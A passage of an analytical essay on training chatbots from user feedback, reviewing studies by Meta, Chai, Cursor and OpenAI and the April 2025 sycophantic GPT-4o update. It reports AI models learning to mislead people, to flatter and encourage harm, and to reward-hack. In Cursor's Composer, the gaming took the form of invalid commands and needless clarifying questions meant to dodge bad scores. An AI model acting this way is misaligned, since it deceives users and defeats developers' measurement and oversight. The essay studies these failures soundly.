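| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

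False claims became more common in five of the six cases. After training, for example, one pitch described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. But the increases are smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. Its most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, reflects Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Under the method that produced the 6.3% gain, Llama's rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.4%.

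The results also don't fit neatly with the idea that deception wins over audiences. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly more successful. Perhaps the audiences liked confident, specific writing, which sometimes led the models to invent details. A company that trains on engagement would still want to know about this, because the audience's choices wouldn't show which details were made up.

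### What simulated users and small models can prove

These experiments replaced real people with language models instructed to enjoy bad advice, and they used an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far weaker than the ones behind commercial chatbots. A sceptic could fairly say that they only show what happens in a simplified setting.

Williams and colleagues reply that their simulated users don't have to be typical. The 2% result applies if a small minority of real people reward harmful answers, which is plausible. They also repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased. Testing this on real people would mean deploying chatbots that might encourage people's addictions, which would be expensive and hard to defend.

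The point about minorities is convincing, but the simulation makes it easy for the chatbot to learn from them. Its vulnerable users all want the same thing, and one conversation in eight gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On Meta's chatbot, only about one message in a thousand got a heart, and real people give feedback for many different reasons. A large company has far more conversations to learn from, which might make up for this, but the simulation can't show whether it would.

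El and Zou checked one of their simulated audiences against real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and participants chose the trained version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. The match is reassuring, though choosing between sales pitches is much simpler than reacting to a therapist.

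Williams and colleagues rely on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) for evidence from real people. Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes and the full story, while students had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

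The rewards imitated human judgement. One came from user votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and pick the better of two answers. Another came from judgements people had made earlier, without a time limit, on similar reading questions. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study usually tried only two or three simple tests before deciding.

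| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. Carelessness by the people checking them doesn't explain the results, since the readers used all their time in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that people found hard to follow but passed the tests they thought of.

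In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this proves. (Micah Carroll also worked on the simulated therapy clients.) They found that the training code cut each story to roughly a tenth of the average length before the model read it. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was too short to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the story at all. A model trained under these conditions learns to give answers that sound right because it can't learn to give correct ones.

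Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer model, which they prompted to reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen told them that information was withheld from the reward models intentionally, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that Wen's paper never mentions the cuts.

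The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard training on annotators' judgements produces these results. A competent developer would make sure that the model and whoever scores it can see the material a question is about. But users, like the patient who asked about her lab results, are often in the same position as the reward model that never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the cuts and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance while the reward still rose. They consider the problem gone because accuracy no longer fell. To a user, this would look much like what Wen and colleagues described, since ratings rise but the answers don't improve.

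Together, the two papers suggest that training on approval improves answers when the judge can check them, but mostly improves their presentation when the judge can't. This is also the reasoning behind asking people for ratings only after they have seen how things turned out. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on user feedback has led commercial chatbots to mislead people.

The objection about model size is harder to answer, because even a model with 27 billion parameters is small. A larger model might hold on to its safety training better, or it might be better at working out which users reward which behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but when they tried longer conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't noticeably increase.

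### Choosing the examples instead

A developer that doesn't trust clicks as feedback can choose the training examples itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2026 Nature paper, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what happens when a developer chooses examples for their warmth. The experiment did not need simulated users, and it included GPT-4o, a large commercial model, and four open models with 8 billion parameters or more.

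Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, and fine-tuned all five models on the results. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which were to keep every factual detail the same while reassuring the user, validating the user's feelings and using the tone of a trusted friend.

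The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four of the study's main tests. Their error rate rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, 8.4 on common misconceptions and 8.6 on medical questions, an average of 7.4. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The original models were wrong in 4% to 35% of cases, depending on the test, so the increase is large for training that was supposed to change only style.

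The gap in error rates between warm and original models also depended on what the user said. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. For example, if a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, a warm model might offer sympathy and then agree.

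Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the content of the training data, so the researchers trained three of the models again on cold, direct versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, but warmth is by far the most likely cause.

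Nobody selected the training examples for mistakes, and if the rewrites followed their instructions, a reviewer who checked each one for accuracy would have approved them all. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from the human writing that language models first learn from, where warmth often goes along with not contradicting people. A model that learns to write more like a caring friend may also learn to tell white lies, as friends do. This explanation is plausible, and it means that a developer can't judge a dataset only by reading its examples, because a model may learn things from them that none of them contains.

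Comparisons by paid annotators have a similar problem. Williams and colleagues cite 2023 work by Sharma and colleagues as some evidence that training on human preferences makes chatbots more sycophantic, though they consider it unclear how much of the sycophancy already came from the original training text. Annotators who reward a polite, agreeable answer may be following their guidelines.

Selecting examples therefore replaces the problems of training on user clicks with problems in the developer's own goals and their side effects. OpenAI trained for a nerdy personality and also got a chatbot that talked about goblins. A developer that cares most about accuracy could train on the cold replies, but a widower who asks about his wife's last illness might be worse off with the colder chatbot, even if it makes fewer errors. Ibrahim and colleagues counted mistakes, which matter a great deal in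 medicine but only partly determine whether a conversation helped. A company that has clinicians write its medical examples will get the clinicians' priorities, which are probably better than a marketing department's but may still differ from the patient's.

Selection has a practical advantage over clicks because the developer knows what it asked for, so it can train a second model on the opposite instruction and compare the two, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. But the developer also has to test the right conversations. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals, and all five refused harmful requests about as often as before. The gap between the warm and original models was much wider, at 12.1 points, when users were both emotional and wrong.

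## Companies' own live tests on their users

Meta, Chai Research and the coding company Cursor have published results from live products, where real people supplied the feedback and used the resulting model. Simulated users, by contrast, reward whatever researchers tell them to reward. In each case, the company was evaluating its own product. The results show fairly clearly that companies can raise the numbers they train for, but provide much less evidence about whether users benefit.

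### Training on hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these hearts. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the team oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 100,000 of the million. On newer conversations, the reward model scored a reply with a heart above one without in about 85% of pairs.

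The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, the team gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons, and 0.3 to a safety score. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
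|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 28% rise amounts to 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The aggressive version also produced about 20,800 extra replies containing "bye" per million prompts, or 74 for every extra heart.

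Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts give an imprecise estimate. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval runs from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts for the aggressive version, and from 7 to 187 for the moderate one. They treated every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts and may give hearts more readily than others, so the intervals should probably be wider. The aggressive version almost certainly increased the rate of hearts, but the moderate version's gain could be noise.

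The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. If the scores are on the usual scale, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. This modest loss could affect many of the conversations in which nobody leaves a heart. The loss is also only a prediction, because a reward model scored the answers.

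### What the hearts taught the chatbot

The trained versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, although their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where people had also left hearts most often in the training data. People who ask when their tax return is due probably won't leave a heart, so a reward model trained on hearts learns little about what makes a good tax answer.

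People often leave a heart as they sign off, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Han and colleagues saw this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version, but both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, such as how else they could help.

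This is reward hacking. It tends to shorten conversations, and the researchers suspect that it hurts long-term engagement. Some users may be better off with shorter conversations, since someone who has just got a recipe doesn't need the chatbot to ask what else she would like to discuss.

The best reply to someone who is unhappy is harder to identify. In one of the paper's examples, a user says that their day is going badly. The baseline's reply ends by asking what is on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart says that tough times are temporary and offers a list of support resources. A person in crisis may need that list, but someone who had an argument at work may have wanted the question, and Meta could not tell from a heart which of them it had helped.

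Han and colleagues report other faults in the reward model. It was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to compensate, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point.

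Hearts can also affect a chatbot that isn't trained on them. The researchers scored ten earlier chatbot versions with the reward model, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. They suggest using the scores, along with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. This would be an easy way to catch a version that users dislike. But a version that told people unwelcome truths more often might also score low, and Meta could then reject it before any user had tried it.

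### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Hearts were common enough only because Meta has so many users. They write that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they also checked how hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down related to retention.

In the analysis, users whose first-day feedback had a 10-percentage-point larger share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent and how many images they requested on the first day. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would mean that about 31.6% do.

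This doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay. People who love trying new apps may be more likely than people who distrust chatbots both to give hearts on their first day and to come back the next week, whichever version of the chatbot they get. Adjusting for first-day activity removes part of this difference, but doesn't account for how people felt about chatbots before they arrived. The A/B test could have provided much better evidence, but Han and colleagues report no retention results from it.

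The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%, whereas the retention figures describe a 10-point change. If the relationship were entirely causal, the predicted increase in the odds of staying, scaled down to the smaller change, would be about 0.02%, or roughly 45 extra users per million if 30% normally stay. More hearts may reflect a broader improvement that matters more, but the correlation gives little reason to expect the hearts themselves to affect retention noticeably.

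Nor would higher retention prove that users benefited, since people can also return out of habit or dependence.

### Fifteen rounds of training for engagement

Another team at Meta made engagement its explicit goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight between August 2024 and March 2025.

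For each version, Meta's team selected conversations from recent use and paid annotators to rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. It trained reward models on these rankings and then trained the chatbot to score well on those models. The training therefore still focused on engagement rather than user benefit, even with paid annotators.

Meta tested each public release for seven days, usually giving the new version and the old one 10% of traffic each. It measured two things:

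engagement breadth = average share of days on which a user was active, counting everyone in the group

engagement depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all

Activity here means something like the number of messages sent. Suppose that in a group of four people, Ana chats on all seven days and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on one day and sends two, and the other two never open the app. Breadth is (1 + 1/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 29%, and depth is 72 / 2, or 36 messages.

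If a new version annoys Ben and he stays away, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 70, although Ana sends no more messages than before. Depth can therefore rise because casual users leave and fall because a better product attracts them, so it is safest to read the two measures together.

The table shows the change in each measure compared with the version then in use. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's on the same prompt, first for prompts from real users and then for prompts from Meta's internal testing.

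| Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

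Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight releases improved engagement. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six releases improved both, because breadth fell in V8 and depth fell in V12. In four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14), the confidence intervals for both measures exclude zero. This is still a strong record for a company that wants people to chat more.

Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 let users ask for pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version. In V10, the characters began sending pictures without being asked, and Nie and colleagues attribute much of that release's gain to this feature. Seven days is also too short to tell whether people will still enjoy the pictures in a month.

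### The release that overfitted

On prompts from real users, the reward model scored V12's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons, the best result of any release. But on internal prompts they won only 43.7%, and when Meta tested V12 on the public, breadth hardly changed and depth fell.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably, so the scores went up without the replies becoming more engaging. By the end of 2024, even the newest reward model agreed with annotators on about 75% of comparisons from logged conversations, and on only 65% of those that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves.

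The team responded with a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 followed the rule, but they report a 68.1% win rate for V14 on user prompts, and V14 had the largest gain in breadth. V11 also exceeded the limit and did well. The 27-point gap between V12's two win rates distinguishes it from the other versions much better than its high score does, but a single failure is weak evidence for either rule.

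Meta noticed the problem because engagement fell. If V12 had learned to flatter people in a way that kept them chatting, it would have passed the same test.

### Four biases in live signals

For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes of a reply, give it a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed well with the reward model trained on annotators' rankings. But the team decided against using any of these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because it found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

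One problem is delayed feedback. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help planning a weekend in Lisbon. The chatbot asks about his budget, and he answers without rating the question. It then writes an itinerary, and he clicks thumbs-up. The question made the itinerary better, but the click counts only toward the itinerary. A model trained on such clicks learns to prefer long answers to clarifying questions.

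People also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot thanks them or wishes them good night. The predictor then learns to favour pleasantries and flattery, much as Meta AI learned to say "bye". Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also varies with what people are doing, and differs, for example, between romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can therefore do well by identifying the type of conversation, without measuring the quality of the reply.

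The predictors also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, a known weakness of ratings on single answers.

Collecting more clicks wouldn't remove these biases. Asking users to compare two replies would reduce the effects of mood and conversation type, but it would probably do less to reduce the bias against clarifying questions, since many people would still pick the reply that answers immediately.

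The team still used the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up to help choose which of several chatbot replies to the same message became a training example. This gives the chatbot less opportunity to exploit errors in the predictions than reinforcement learning would, but user signals still influence what it learns. Han and colleagues, another team at the same company, had used hearts as a direct reward.

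### What CharacterFlywheel did not measure

Nie and colleagues describe their product as a place for entertainment, social connection and well-being. They do not report any measure of users' well-being, or say whether people felt less lonely or were glad of the time they had spent.

They did track many features of the replies, and some of the improvements were clearly good for users. Characters replied to Spanish speakers in Spanish 58% of the time in V13 and 98% in V15. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions in test chats fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, so people who designed a character were more likely to get the one they wanted.

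Engagement is a fairly reasonable goal for entertainment. Someone who comes back to a detective character most evenings probably enjoys it, as people enjoy a television series. But people also use these characters for romance and comfort. If a teenager talks to one every night because he finds his classmates difficult, a 19% rise in his messages could mean he has found good company or is withdrawing further. Meta would need to ask him, or follow him for longer than a week, to find out.

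### Chai's earlier experiment

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI friends and fictional characters, had already published an experiment of this kind in 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) state that social chatbots should be optimised for engagement. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it write several replies, usually four, and used a reward model to choose which one the user saw. The best versions lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

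In a 30-day test on new users, the company compared three reward models with the unassisted chatbot:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations by the largest amount gave the smallest improvement in retention. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace improved retention more, though it hardly lengthened conversations. This somewhat supports the companies' argument that good service matters more for retention than keeping people talking. A developer that has to choose between conversation length and retention as a measure should probably prefer retention.

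Most of Chai's star ratings also provided little information. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, so ratings were much more common than Meta's hearts, but 84.3% of them were the maximum four stars. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%, which suggests that the few low ratings contained most of the useful information.

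### When users keep or discard the work

Coding tools can use a different signal, whether programmers accept or reject their suggestions. Programmers have a practical reason to reject a bad suggestion, because the program may not run with it. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on these decisions.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes Tab, a model that predicts what a programmer will type next. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it, and doesn't have to stop work to rate it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

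In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor releases a new version to users and collects the next batch of data within about two hours, so that the model learns from reactions to its current behaviour.

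The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers were interrupted less often. If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, the new model would show 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. This is good evidence that the tool became less disruptive. The reward made that possible because it sometimes favored making no suggestion, whereas a chatbot trained on heart reactions gets no reward for withholding a message.

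Cursor later extended this approach to Composer, a model that carries out larger tasks, such as editing several files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could train, check and release an improved version about every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

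These changes are in the right direction but small, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter delays may also have improved people's mood. At Chai, adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, even though the replies did not change.

### How Cursor's model cheated

Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of reward hacking. One involved the commands that Composer often has to issue to other programs, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which such a command was invalid, so Composer learned to avoid a bad score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

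In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the share of responses with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

At Meta, by contrast, thumbs-up ratings discouraged clarifying questions. A programmer who asks Composer to delete old customer records would want it to check which ones, but not to keep asking questions. A good assistant has to judge when a question is worth the interruption, and training on either company's signal did not reliably produce that judgment.

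Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to detect, because real users want to get things done and won't be satisfied with a high score. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. This argument works only for faults that users notice. If code runs perfectly but has a security hole, the hole may stay in the program for years and the code may count as a success.

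Avoiding live feedback wouldn't prevent cheating either. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5, a later model, also found unexpected ways to cheat on artificial tasks. In one type of task, the company removes a feature from a program, asks the model to rebuild it, and rewards it for passing automatic tests.

### What kept code can prove

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, explain how Cursor judges changes to the software that surrounds its models. One measure, "Keep Rate," is the share of the model's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods. The company also has a language model read the user's next message for signs that the code worked, such as moving on to the next feature, or that it failed, such as pasting in an error report.

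Both measures improve on Meta's simplest signal, which is whether the user sends another message. Cursor also uses them to reject changes that don't help. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarising earlier work made almost no difference to quality, so the company dropped the idea.

Whether a programmer keeps code is a better sign of user benefit than whether a user taps a heart, because the programmer has usually had a chance to see whether the code works. Cursor also waits before checking whether the code is still there, which gives programmers time to find some mistakes. But they may also keep code because nobody has read it or because replacing it would take too long. If programmers review less of what the model writes, the Keep Rate could rise while the quality of their projects falls.

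*Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), a study of Cursor's effect on software projects, raises a similar doubt about acceptance. It cites earlier research in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 proposed changes written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This high rate might reflect lasting gains in productivity, or the accepted changes might together make a project harder to maintain. It also doesn't show whether programmers finished sooner, which requires timing people with and without the tool.

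The companies' tests differ mainly in how soon and how directly the signal reflects what users needed:

| Test | What the company optimised | What it measured | What it left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, Han and colleagues | Predicted hearts, plus helpfulness and safety scores | Hearts, tone, goodbyes, and predicted helpfulness and safety | Retention during the test, wellbeing |
| Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues | Replies that annotators found engaging, with some use of clicks | Days active and activity per active user over seven days | Longer-term effects, wellbeing |
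| Chai, Irvine and colleagues | Continued chats and fewer requests for a different reply | Conversation length, replaced replies and retention over 30 days | Loneliness, wellbeing, whether users valued the time |
| Cursor Tab, Jain | Accepted suggestions, with a penalty for rejected ones | Number of suggestions and acceptance rate | Time saved, later faults in accepted code |
| Cursor Composer, Jackson and colleagues | Users' responses to the model's work | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages and delays | Time saved, long-term code quality |
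| Cursor's surrounding software, Heule and Katz | Quality and cost of the model's work | Code kept, apparent satisfaction, speed and computing use | Whether programmers had checked the code they kept |

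## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in an A/B test. Three days after the rollout finished, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered users. This is the best-documented case of a company training on user feedback and getting a worse product. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

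### Four days in April

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. A version known inside the company as HH was the clear winner.

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder reported that the company said it had changed how the model saves memories and made it better at science and mathematics. The company also said it wanted the model to steer conversations towards "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update improved "both intelligence and personality", but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering people.

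Users complained straight away. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists worse replies that users reported. When one person wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them. People share replies like these because they are shocking, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way.

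By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

That version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced, and they were more balanced than HH's. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days, but hundreds of millions of people went back to a version that was still sycophantic, though less so.

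### What changed in the training

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update combined changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

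Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Take the man whose business plan isn't ready. Suppose that the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the main reward has 70% of the weight and the thumbs reward 30%, then

candid answer's lead = 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05

The thumbs reward has cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.05, but training still favours candour. Now suppose that a better memory lets the chatbot flatter him about things he really cares about, which doubles the flattering answer's advantage in thumbs to 0.6. If OpenAI had changed only the memory, the candid answer would still lead by 0.2, because clicks wouldn't count. With both changes,

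candid answer's lead = 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.04

and training favours flattery, which neither change would have caused alone. Whether memory actually played this part is uncertain. OpenAI has seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, which is that the teams that examined what went into HH concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

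Another kind of user feedback, besides thumbs, may also have contributed to the sycophancy. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, in passages that a reader posted online, reports that ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. If GG had also learned from these choices, that could explain why it was already sycophantic before the new thumbs reward was added.

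The Journal also reports that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users preferred the model, so engineers kept relying on those signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. OpenAI had therefore seen popularity rise without much gain in measured ability before it launched HH. The training may still have been useful, because a clearer or friendlier explanation can help someone without improving a science score.

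How much of HH's flattery came from the thumbs reward is still unknown. The best way to find out would be to train HH again without that reward, then without the memory changes, and compare how much each version flatters people. OpenAI has not published such a comparison, and it called its own explanation an "early assessment". Its later report on goblins was more informative because it gave the share of cases in which the faulty reward scored answers with goblins higher. The same figure for the thumbs reward would show how often it favored flattering answers.

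### How HH passed the checks

OpenAI first ran offline tests, which use fixed prompts to measure things like mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. HH's results generally looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy, although the company had written rules against it for its models and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made it part of the release process.

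A test of that kind would probably have caught HH's sycophancy, since HH called a soggy cereal cafe a promising idea, but it might have missed a subtler problem. In a study by Williams and colleagues, a simulated therapist learned to encourage addiction in a few of its users, yet its scores on standard sycophancy tests didn't change.

The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A user who wants praise for his plan isn't malicious, and an answer that calls the plan brilliant doesn't look dangerous on its own. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases.

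The two accounts of the staff's hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", differ. According to OpenAI, some testers felt that the model was slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

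Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never recorded it as a test result. OpenAI has an obvious interest in remembering the warning as vague, and members of the team in remembering it as precise. The messages in the Slack channel would probably show how precise it was.

Finally, OpenAI ran the A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version, HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. This counts against the argument that return visits are a safer measure than thumbs ratings because people who feel cheated can stay away. Perhaps the test was too short for people to tire of the flattery. Fortune quoted one observer who thought flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons but annoy people when they are everywhere. Or flattery may really bring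 some people back, which would be worse.

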